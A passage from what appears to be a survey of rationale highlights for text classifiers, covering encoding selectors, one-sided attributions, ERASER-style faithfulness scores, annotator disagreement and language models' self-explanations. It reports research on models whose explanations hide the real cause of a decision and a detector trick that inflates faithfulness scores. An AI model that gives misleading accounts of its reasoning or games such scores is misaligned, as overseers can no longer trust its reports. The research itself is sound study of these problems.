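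In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, but an ordinary classifier given the same fragments reached only about 58%, so the fragments contained little real opinion. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised quirks of the training set. To correct this, they add a network that searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor relies on full stops, such words are easy to find, and further training makes the predictor favour neither label when given them. With about a tenth of the text selected, this method raised the F1 score for overlap between the highlights and human marks from 48.8 to 57.8 for reviews of a beer's appearance, with smaller gains for aroma and palate.

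### Deciding on one passage and showing another

A highlighted word that looks sensible can be more misleading than a highlighted full stop, which would at least make a reader suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, even more strongly than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label from negative to positive. But a selector trained on passages that people marked will avoid highlighting "Iran", because people tend not to give such a reason openly. It can choose the label "negative" because of "Iran" and then pass "disappointed" to the predictor.

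Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. Within the system, "disappointed" is strong evidence of a negative label, because the selector passes it on only after computing that label. The highlight is also the predictor's only input, so it meets the usual standard of faithfulness for select-then-predict models, even though it does not show the cause of the decision.

This matters most in a dispute. If a customer suspects that a company's system flagged the message because of their surname, they could not check this from a highlight on the remark about the office. A developer could test it by changing the surname and rerunning the whole system.

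### Labels that have no passage

Some labels describe an absence, which no single phrase can show. For example, a message counts as "not a threat" because it contains no threatening passage. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a select-then-predict model can still predict such a label. The selector gives the predictor words that fit none of the other labels, and the predictor assigns the remaining one by default. The label may well be correct, but the highlight is either empty or arbitrary.

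An employee checking whether the classifier missed a threat then has little information. In an unmarked message, the remark about the office may have affected the score, but not enough for the classifier to label the message a threat, or it may have had no effect. If the system marks passages only in messages that it labels as threats, the presence or absence of a highlight conveys the label, regardless of how readers interpret unmarked messages.

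*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) analyses the same problem mathematically. In one example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Temperature is the only cause of sales, so a faithful selector would pick it every day. But a selector trained to pick as little as possible can leave it out on all the warm days. The predictor can learn that a blank means "warm", so its predictions remain perfect even though the explanation omits the cause of every sale.

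Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual training objective can favour such omissions. They also derive a lower bound on how often the system misidentifies the important features, and the error rates in their experiments were often close to this bound. As a remedy, they replace omitted values with random draws from the data instead of a fixed blank, so that the predictor cannot easily detect that anything is missing. They tested this on numerical data, images and gene measurements, but not on text.

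### Highlights that make a label look too certain

Post hoc attribution explains a classifier that is already trained, so a selector and a predictor cannot develop a code between them. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) trace a different weakness to how the popular methods score words. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all score the words for or against a chosen label. The list of scores for text *x* and label *c*, written *e*(*x*, *c*), differs from *e*(*x*, *c*′) for at least some pairs of labels. Jethani and colleagues call such methods class-dependent.

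They prove three results, writing *F* for the true probabilities in the data and *x*ₙ for the top-scoring *n* per cent of the text.

**Lemma 1.** If a class-dependent method receives the true label *y*, that label can be easier to predict from the highlight than from the full text. For some methods and data, log *F*(*y* | *x*ₙ) is greater on average than log *F*(*y* | *x*).

The proof uses a small example. A record has two values, one drawn at random between 0 and 1 and the other always 0.5, and the probability of a "yes" label is their average. If the random value is 0.1, the full record gives "yes" a probability of 0.30. The method hides the random value whenever it counts against the true label. If the label is "yes", the reader sees only the 0.5, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.50. If the label is "no", the reader sees the 0.1, which gives "no" a probability of 0.70, the same as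 the full record does. The true label never looks less likely than it does from the full record, and sometimes looks more likely.

With text, the same thing happens when a highlight omits words that count against the label. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital discharge summary that says the patient "denies chest pain". Based on the full summary, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. Without "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. The percentages are illustrative.

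**Lemma 2.** A method whose highlights depend only on the text cannot produce this advantage on average, because computing a highlight from the text cannot add information about the label that the text lacks.

Lemma 1 mainly concerns researchers, who have the true labels and can use them to inflate a method's benchmark score. The system on the employee's screen has only the prediction that the classifier computed from the text, so Lemma 2 applies.

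**Lemma 3.** For some highlighting methods and some texts *x*, the classifier scores the predicted label *ŷ* higher on the highlight *x*ₙ chosen to explain that label than on the full text, that is, *F*(*ŷ* | *x*ₙ) > *F*(*ŷ* | *x*).

Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician who is starting a shift and has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death. If the highlights show only what raises the risk, the clinician misses the evidence that lowers it, including facts that might affect treatment.

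Their alternative is distribution-aware attribution, which prefers highlights that leave the probabilities of all the labels close to what the full text gives. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For two labels with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* from the full text, and *q* and 1 − *q* from the highlight, it is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

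In the readmission example, *p* is 0.55. A highlight without "denies" gives a *q* of 0.80 and a divergence of 0.159. If adding "denies" brought *q* down to 0.57, the divergence would be 0.001. A method that maximised the probability of readmission would choose the highlight without "denies", and a distribution-aware method would choose the one with it.

The practical advantage is less clear for text. Jethani and colleagues measured how well the top-scoring parts of an input predicted the true label, averaged over highlights of every length. When the class-dependent methods explained the predicted label, distribution-aware methods scored best on heart traces and retinal photographs. On discharge summaries, LIME scored −0.614 and the better distribution-aware method scored −0.618 (higher is better), with overlapping confidence intervals. Jethani and colleagues suggest that their methods may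 fall short because these methods do not optimise the measure directly.

### When the choice of words is itself a clue

Jethani and colleagues compare the highlight with the full text. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) compares it with the marked words alone. Let *v* be a set of positions in the text, *a* the words found there, and *E* an indicator that equals 1 if the method highlighted exactly those positions. A method is encoding if, for some highlights it produces, the label *y* still depends on *E* given *a*, meaning that learning which positions the method chose changes the probability of the label even when the words there are already known.

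One of their examples has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When *c* is 1, the label matches *a* nine times out of ten. When *c* is 0, it matches *b* nine times out of ten. The highlighter shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never shows *c*. Someone who knows only that *a* is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7. Someone who also knows how the highlighter works can infer from the highlighting of *a* that *c* is 1, and should raise the probability to 0.9.

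In the employee's message, the refund clause corresponds to *c*, because it affects whether the remark about the office is a threat. A highlighter is encoding if it marks the remark only when the rest of the message makes it threatening, and never marks the rest. Puli and colleagues say that when a method is not encoding, "what you see is what you get", meaning that the highlight includes all the informative words the method used to choose it.

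Several established scores fail to penalise encoding. ROAR and a score that Puli and colleagues name after FRESH both test whether the words outside the highlight still predict the label. In the example, those words do not predict it, because *c* is useless without the input that the highlighter removed, so the encoding highlighter gets a perfect score. EVAL-X measures how well the marked values alone predict the label. Only a highlighter that does not encode can get the best possible EVAL-X score. But if the highlight can contain only one input, the encoding highlighter scores −0.44, while a highlighter that always shows *c* scores −0.69, which is no better than guessing.

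Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of which words to highlight adds. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, every encoding method scores below every non-encoding method. STRIPE-X then ranks a highlighter that always shows the useless *c* above one that shows whichever of *a* and *b* matters, although the employee would probably prefer the second if the rest of the message were also on the screen.

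Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive the condition a selector must meet to avoid this problem entirely. They use "label leakage" for roughly what Puli and colleagues call encoding, and "feature leakage" for clues about the omitted values. A selector has neither if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. For text, this means that changing words outside a highlight never changes the probability of selecting that highlight.

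Few highlighters could meet this condition. Even a careful person who marks the most threatening sentence in a message fails it, because a worse sentence elsewhere would have changed their choice. Oosterhuis and colleagues provide a method that meets it. The method starts with everything hidden, reveals a few parts of the input, and uses only what it has already revealed to decide whether to reveal more. It can never take back a choice. Because it has seen nothing when it makes its first choice, that choice must follow the same rule for every input, which seems awkward for messages whose key phrase could be anywhere.

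### Highlights chosen by language models

Puli and colleagues also tested whether a language model's highlights encode the label. They gave Llama 3 a set of 10,000 artificial reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to classify the sentiment about the film and list the words behind its answer, including all the words it had looked at.

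For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, the method listed only "hollow". When the ending reversed the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the data, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest possible score for a non-encoding method.

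The prompt may have contributed to this, because it also included an instruction to select as few words as possible, and a short list cannot always include everything the model used. The test also covered only one model and one artificial type of review.

Research on newer models' explanations in general is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting what it would do in related cases. But some explanations were still misleading. In a dilemma about whether to swerve, one model's choice contradicted its explanation once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

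In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to show what would have changed their decision. Larger models' edits were more faithful. When the prompt had models work from a rationale, their edits were smaller and closer to the passages people marked, but less faithful to the models' own decisions.

### Deciding first and verifying the evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg's repair is to stop pretending that the highlight came before the decision. They call it predict-select-verify:

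1. The classifier chooses a label from the full text.
2. A selector proposes a passage as evidence for that label.
3. The program runs the same classifier on the passage alone, and accepts the passage only if the label stays the same.

In the invented figures used earlier for Shapley values, the remark about the office scored 0.60 for "threat" on its own, and the refund clause scored 0.15. If the classifier flags anything above 0.5, the remark passes the check and the refund clause fails it. The classifier must handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg also train it on texts with random words hidden.

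The employee may take a highlight either as a summary made before the decision or as evidence chosen after it. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither reading, because its selector may or may not have chosen a label first. To produce a true summary, the selector would need to work without any information about the classification task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model. Predict-select-verify has the advantage of guaranteeing the evidence reading. It does not reduce accuracy, and the selector cannot pass a hidden code to the predictor, because the label already exists.

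*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models need a similar separation between making the decision and writing the explanation if the explanation is to be faithful. A developer could request the label first, then a quotation, and then a label for the quotation alone. But the paper also points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so one successful check might be luck, and repeating it would help.

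### Why this label and not another

Many passages can pass the check. In a long, mixed product review, the single word "nice" might be enough for the label "positive", but the reader learns almost nothing from it. To choose a more useful passage, Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research about how people explain things to each other. People who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", and the answer depends on Q. Jacovi and Goldberg call P the fact and Q the foil.

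The refund message shows why someone has to name the foil. "I know where your office is" may explain why the classifier chose "threat" over "ordinary complaint", but it doesn't explain the choice over "disclosing a location", since the remark fits both "threat" and "disclosing a location". The refund clause contains the words that separate those two labels.

A contrastive highlight identifies such words. The employee picks another label, the foil, and marks a passage *h* that seems to support it. The program then runs the classifier on *h* alone. If the classifier does not choose the foil, the employee learns that the passage alone does not produce it. If the classifier does choose the foil, the program searches for the shortest highlight that contains *h*, adds at least one word and restores the original label. The added words explain why the classifier chose the original label over the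 foil. A program can also run this procedure automatically for every other label, starting each time from the longest passage that produces that label.

Jacovi and Goldberg applied this procedure to a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's profits. A classifier had wrongly filed the story under science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, it would have chosen business, and adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the label. This helps a developer by identifying the words behind the mistake. However, Jacovi and Goldberg chose their examples for illustration and did not measure how often the procedure gives a helpful answer. The procedure also relies on brute-force search, which requires much more computation for long texts.

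Naming a foil also helps with negative decisions. Verification alone is nearly worthless for them. A blank message scored only 0.05 for "threat" in the invented figures, so an empty highlight would count as verified evidence for "not a threat". Suppose the customer wrote, "I know where your office is, so I can collect the cheque myself", and the classifier labelled it harmless. The employee could mark the first six words as evidence of a threat. If the classifier also labelled those words alone a threat, the program would look for the shortest addition that changed the label back to harmless, perhaps "collect the cheque".

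### What a verified highlight leaves out

If the classifier had wrongly called that same message a threat, predict-select-verify could mark the first six words, confirm that they support the label, and leave the words about the cheque unmarked. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the passage includes all the evidence the classifier considered. Lemma 3 still applies because the check covers only the label. A highlight that raises the label's probability from 55% to 80% passes, and so does one that leaves it unchanged.

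Contrastive highlights can reveal the missing evidence, but only if someone suspects another label or the system goes through every label. A display could instead show both sides from the start. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, support systems that present competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each, without recommending one. In an experiment on reporting illegal content, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found that when the AI made errors, people lost less accuracy with a for-and-against display than with a conventional explanation. Reading both sides takes more effort, and the median decision took 236 seconds instead of 204.

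The proofs show that one-sided or encoding highlights can mislead, but not how often they mislead real reviewers. They mostly concern what someone could infer from the highlight alone, whereas an employee usually has the whole message on the screen, with "denies" or "collect the cheque" only a few words away from the bold text. A code that a neural network reads easily, such as the number of marked words, may mean nothing to a person, but a missing "denies" could mislead anyone who reads only the highlights. Jethani and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research. The study design in *eTracer* (2026) is one way to measure it. Participants check sentences against a source with no highlights, with only supporting passages highlighted, or with contradicting passages also highlighted in red. Human annotators made all the highlights, so a difference between the groups cannot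 be due to a model marking the wrong words.

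## Automatic tests of rationales

A study like that needs people to read and decide. Researchers more often score highlights with a program, which can process thousands of texts.

### Running the classifier on parts of the text

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets into a common format and proposed a standard set of scores for them. In every dataset, people had labelled the texts and marked passages that supported the labels. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to full reports of medical trials.

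Suppose a new classifier gives the refund message a score of 0.90 for "threat". It gives 0.85 to "I know where your office is" alone, and 0.30 to the message without those words. The two main ERASER scores are then:

sufficiency gap = full text − passage alone = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

comprehensiveness = full text − text without the passage = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

The small gap means the passage alone almost reproduces the original score. The high comprehensiveness means the score falls sharply without the passage. DeYoung and colleagues call the gap "sufficiency", so a lower sufficiency is better in their tables. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the subtraction and would report −0.05. Metzner and colleagues subtract the gap from 1 and would report 0.95. Anyone comparing papers has to check which version each one uses.

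A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the customer had also written "I know where you live", the remark about the office might still score 0.85 alone, but the rest of the message might also score 0.85. The sufficiency gap and the comprehensiveness would then both be 0.05, because the highlight would contain enough to support the label but omit a second reason for it.

The gap can also be negative. In the hospital example from Jethani and colleagues, leaving out "denies" raised the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%, a gap of −0.25. On a scale where lower is better, that highlight scores better than one that reproduces the 55% exactly, so the score can reward one-sided highlights. In a film review example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), people had marked "the greatest family-oriented", and the classifier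 was more confident that the review was positive given only those words than given the whole sentence.

Many highlighting methods give every word a score without deciding where the highlight ends. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the drops in the classifier's score. They do the same for sufficiency, but keep only those words instead of removing them. Researchers call such an average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. DeYoung and colleagues also compute it for words ranked at random, because a classifier's score may change sharply when any words are removed.

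### Overlap with passages that people marked

Suppose an annotator marks eight words of the refund message, "by Friday, I know where your office is", and the system highlights the last six. All the highlighted words are among the annotator's, so precision is 1. They cover six of the annotator's eight words, so recall is 0.75. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

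Span overlap compares whole passages by dividing the number of words they share by the number in either, which here is 6/8, or 0.75. ERASER counts an overlap above 0.5 as a match and calculates an F1 score from the matches. If the annotator had marked all 13 words, the overlap would be 0.46 and the highlight would get no credit, although its token F1 would still be 0.63.

Neither calculation runs the classifier, so overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In one test, DeYoung and colleagues trained the select-then-predict model of Lei and colleagues on sentence pairs, with and without human marks. The marks raised token F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, but the label prediction score only from 0.90 to 0.92.

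The two kinds of score can also rank methods differently. The table shows results for one classifier of film reviews. The first column shows how well each method ranks human-marked words above unmarked ones, with a maximum score of 1.

| Method | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
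| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's rationales matched people's rationales best. LIME's matched them little better than random words did, but scored best on both measures that use the classifier.

### Requiring the label and the evidence together

FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that Thorne and colleagues built from Wikipedia in 2018, tests whether a system can support its label with the right evidence. The system receives a claim, retrieves sentences, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. An answer of "supported" or "refuted" counts only if the label is correct and the retrieved sentences include a complete set of the evidence that annotators recorded. If a claim needs two sentences, a system that finds only one gets no credit, even if its label is correct. When the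 correct label is "not enough information", there is no evidence to find, so only the label is scored.

Separate scores for labels and evidence cannot replace this joint score. If a system labels 88 of 100 claims correctly and finds the right evidence for 84, it may have done both for anywhere from 72 to 84 claims. A reviewer who reads the evidence before accepting a label would care about the joint score, since a correct label with irrelevant evidence may look like a mistake.

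The joint score still relies on human marks, so it has the same limit as overlap. A system could guess the label from the wording of the claim, find the evidence separately, and get full credit. Valid evidence that the annotators missed would also count as wrong.

### Explanations that only restate the label

Free-text explanations need a different test because they don't pick out words that can be removed from the input. An older approach checks whether another model predicts the label more accurately when it also reads the explanation. But an explanation that only restates the label, such as "this is a threat because the customer is threatening the company", would do very well on that test without giving the employee any new information.

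Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one, a sentence that merely combines the input with the label. One of their examples is a pair of sentences, "A dog running in the surf" and "A dog is at the beach", where the first implies the second. The empty explanation is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." They train one evaluator to predict the label from the empty explanation alone and another to predict it from both explanations. The score is

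REV = log(probability of the label with both) − log(probability with the empty one alone)

In an invented example, the empty explanation gives the label a probability of 0.80. Adding "surf is found where the sea meets a beach" raises it to 0.95, for a REV of 0.17. An explanation that repeats the empty one leaves the probability at 0.80 and scores 0. Adding "the dog may be in a swimming pool" instead lowers it to 0.60, for a REV of −0.29.

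On a set of common-sense questions, the empty explanations scored quite high on two accuracy-based measures but low on REV. Explanations written by people scored highest on all three. REV can also be positive for a wrong label if the explanation adds new information supporting that label, so Chen and colleagues recommend using it alongside accuracy. The evaluators are separate from the model that wrote the explanation, so a high REV shows that the explanation is informative, but not that it describes how the model decided.

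### Better scores from the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues found a way to raise ERASER scores without changing a classifier's labels or highlights. They add a second model that detects whether an input is an ordinary text, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier. For the other two, the program outputs full confidence in the predicted label if the input is a highlight on its own and zero confidence if the highlight has been removed.

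The employee would see the same screen for the refund message, and the full text would still score 0.90. But the passage alone would now score 1 and the rest of the message 0, so comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and the sufficiency gap would fall from 0.05 to −0.10.

This works so well because the combined score, comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency gap, depends only on how the classifier scores fragments, which it never has to classify in ordinary use. The combined score was originally 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The score for the full text cancels out in the subtraction, leaving the score for the rationale alone minus the score for the remaining text, or 0.85 − 0.30.

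The table gives Hsia and colleagues' results for film reviews, with a tenth of each review highlighted. The classifier's F1 was 92.4 throughout.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, before | After | Combined score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

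With the trick, random highlights score higher than every method without it. Few developers would deliberately cheat by putting such a detector in a product, but the underlying problem also affects ordinary tests. When a classifier's score falls after words are deleted, the text may have lost evidence, or it may just look strange with words missing. Some researchers retrain the classifier on texts with words removed, so that fragments are no longer strange. Hsia and colleagues object that this tests a different classifier from the one that needs explaining.

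EVAL-X, introduced in the previous section, uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. Its designers wanted it to catch highlights that encode the label, but Hsia and colleagues report two simple encoding methods that get optimal EVAL-X scores. Puli and colleagues, however, prove that only a highlighter that does not encode can get the best score. They use the log of the probability that the evaluator gives the correct label, while Hsia and colleagues describe EVAL-X in terms of accuracy and a ranking measure. This may explain the apparent conflict, because a highlighter can get every label right without getting the probabilities right.

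### Comparing scores between classifiers

Even without cheating, a score of 0.60 can be excellent for one classifier and mediocre for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two tiny models that each add up four weighted inputs, so the correct explanation of each model is its list of weights.

| | Weights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
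|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Edin and colleagues remove one input at a time and average the total fall over all the steps. When they remove the most important inputs first, the total fall for model A is 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For model B it is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Their version of sufficiency removes the least important inputs first. Both explanations are perfect, but model B's gets better scores because the model relies mainly on one input.

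Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for that classifier and text, and to rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect explanations now get a comprehensiveness of 1. The limits vary widely among real classifiers. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared raw scores across models. They show that normalising can change which model appears most faithful. Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which takes too long for all but very short texts. They therefore offer a faster search that keeps only the most promising partial orderings. The normalised score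 still depends on how the classifier handles fragments.

Kamp and colleagues found the same dependence on the classifier when they scored human marks on six datasets with four small language models. The words outside the marked passages generally helped BERT's predictions, but removing them generally made a newer model, ModernBERT, more confident. The marks were identical, so the difference came from the models. They suggest reading sufficiency as a measure of how much the surrounding text affects the prediction.

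They also tested whether passages with good sufficiency scores are worth training on. During training, they pushed each model's attention towards the marked words, then compared its accuracy with that of an ordinary model. A good sufficiency score did not predict an improvement, and it was unrelated to how well a model could learn to find the marked words. Training on the marks sometimes helped when the test texts covered new topics, but this varied by task and model.

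Metzner and colleagues reached a similar result, measured in macro F1, with their cancer reports. They used sufficiency to discard weak passages before adding the rest to the training data. A lenient filter removed about 2,500 of the 96,679 passages, and a strict one about 15,700.

| Added to the reports | Standard model | Model with extra attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 0.571 | 0.617 |
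| Passages after lenient filter | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Passages after strict filter | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| More reports instead | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The strict filter helped one model slightly and hurt the other. Extra reports helped both models most, as with accuracy. One possible reason for the filter's weak results is that the classifier can already handle passages with high sufficiency scores, so it learns little from them. Specialists had marked all these passages as good reasons for the diagnosis, so a low score did not necessarily mean a bad passage.

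### How people decide what to mark

Overlap scores treat human marks as the correct answer, but people often choose different words to justify the same label. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, asked 332 people to label ten film reviews and mark the words that supported each label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on labels was at least 0.8 for every review and exactly 1 for six, but agreement on the marked words averaged only about 0.3. Nearly everyone marked a few obvious words in each review, but people differed over indirect remarks, negation and complicated sentences.

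The wording of the instructions made little difference to how much participants marked. Those told to select the most important words and phrases marked about as much as those told to select *all* the relevant ones. The interface mattered much more. With one set of instructions, the median participant marked 14.2% of the words when they could drag across a phrase, but 5.7% when they had to click each word. Participants who could drag tended to mark "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark only "worst movie".

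This can change a system's score considerably. If an annotator of the refund message had to click each word, they might mark only "know" and "office". Token F1 for the six-word highlight would then fall from 0.86 to 0.50, and span overlap from 0.75 to 0.33, with the same classifier and the same highlight.

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets, partly because they measure something easier. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report 0.71, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.84 for two people who checked passages proposed by a language model. People may agree more readily when they check a suggestion than when they choose for themselves, and the texts were also single sentences. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) found low agreement even between pairs of legal experts who marked the decisive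 passages in human rights cases.

Researchers usually combine several people's marks by keeping the words that a majority chose. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping every word that anyone marked, and with weighting each word by how many people marked it. The comparison used the English posts in HateXplain and Portuguese comments about politicians. Agreement on the marked words was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments, which two experts had annotated.

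Muscato and colleagues found that softer versions of the marks generally improved models' scores, but the best choice varied by dataset and measure. They also compared two ways of training a model on human marks. One did better on most of the standard sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, while the other did better on versions of those scores that weight words by importance. Which method appears more faithful can therefore depend on which version is reported. They ran each model with a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

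People can also mark the same words and choose different labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain posts that some annotators called hate speech and others called offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58.2% had a span overlap above 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words. Average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference small enough to be chance. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly saw the same evidence but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

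*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives an example from a task about whether a description fits a scene. An annotator chose "neutral" on one occasion, noting that the people could be in Colorado, and "contradiction" on another, noting that there was no evidence they were. Two employees could likewise both mark "I know where your office is" but disagree about whether it amounts to a threat. A highlight that matches human marks perfectly would not settle their disagreement, which depends on how they read the rule.

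### Passages named by language models

A language model can name the words behind its own answer, and researchers can test those words like any other highlight. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) did this with four open models, including Gemma3 and Qwen3. On English film reviews, agreement between the models' choices and people's was moderate, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On climate claims it was only 0.12 to 0.24, but agreement among the human annotators was also low, at 0.36.

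To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the words the model had named and measured how much its preference for its answer fell. In film reviews and news articles about forced labour, masking the first 5% to 10% of words reduced this preference more when the words came from the model's own list than when they came from attribution methods. Those methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, or to a news agency's name.

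However, the comparison gave the models' own lists an advantage. For those lists, the researchers searched for the masking order that produced the largest drop, while for the attribution methods they followed each method's own ranking. Masking the listed words in random order had a weaker effect. The researchers also requested passages only after correct answers, so the test does not cover the mistakes that a reviewer most needs to catch. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues that found attribution methods more faithful than language models' own explanations, so it is still unclear which approach is more faithful.

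*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested whether models could edit texts to change the labels they had given them. Among models with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters, each doubling in size made the edits about 12 percentage points more likely to succeed. This test doesn't need human marks, and it avoids the broken fragments that masking creates because the edited text is usually still readable.

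*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether an explanation of one of a model's answers helps to predict another. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation of the first answer. It saw the first answer in both cases, so the comparison resembles one between a label alone and a label with a rationale.

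| Added to the first answer | Change in exact predictions, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Both | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Whole sentences helped far more than single words, which barely helped. Rewriting the influential evidence as a fluent sentence added only about two points. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from useful information about the passage, and less from information about how that model works. The reader was also a language model, and the task was question answering, so people reviewing labels may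 respond differently.

Other recent results are fairly positive. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the mistakes other models made when predicting the best models' behaviour. Larger models in one family gave more helpful explanations, but commercial models showed no clear trend. *From Plausible to Actionable* nevertheless argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations, partly because a model's output can vary between runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence.

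### What a good score justifies

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the label that the classifier predicted, even if it is wrong. Suppose the customer wrote, "I know where your office is, so I can collect the cheque myself", and the classifier called it a threat with a score of 0.90. If the highlighted first six words scored 0.85 alone and the rest scored 0.30, sufficiency would be 0.05 and comprehensiveness would be 0.60, the same as for the real threat. Both results are good even though the label is wrong. A developer could use them to find the cause of the mistake, but an employee should not take them as a reason to accept the label.

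The scores are most useful for choosing between highlighting methods for the same classifier. If the highlights are equally long and the program removes words in the same way, the method with the better score probably comes closer to showing what influences that classifier. It should also score clearly better than randomly chosen words. This is reasonable evidence for picking a method, provided that nobody has tuned the classifier to the test. Comparing different classifiers requires at least normalised scores. DeYoung and colleagues don't report these scores at all for select-then-predict models, because the final classifier saw only the selected words.

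A bad score can be more informative than a good one. If removing the highlighted words barely changes the classifier's output, and the text doesn't make the same point elsewhere, the interface shouldn't present them as the cause of the decision. Low overlap with human highlights is weaker evidence of a problem, since two careful people's highlights may overlap just as little.

High overlap gives some reason to expect that people will find the highlight sensible. A sensible highlight could save an employee time when the label is correct or make a wrong label more convincing, and the overlap score would be the same in both cases.

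## Experiments in which people see only the passage

Researchers can find out how much a highlight tells people by hiding the rest of the text and asking for the label. They can also hide the highlighted words, or leave everything visible and ask whether the highlight is convincing. Applied to the refund message, the three designs would look like this:

| What the reader sees | Question for the reader | What the answers measure |
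|---|---|---|
| "… I know where your office is." | Is this a threat? | Whether the passage conveys the label |
| "If the refund isn't here by Friday, …" | Is this a threat? | Whether the passage leaves anything out |
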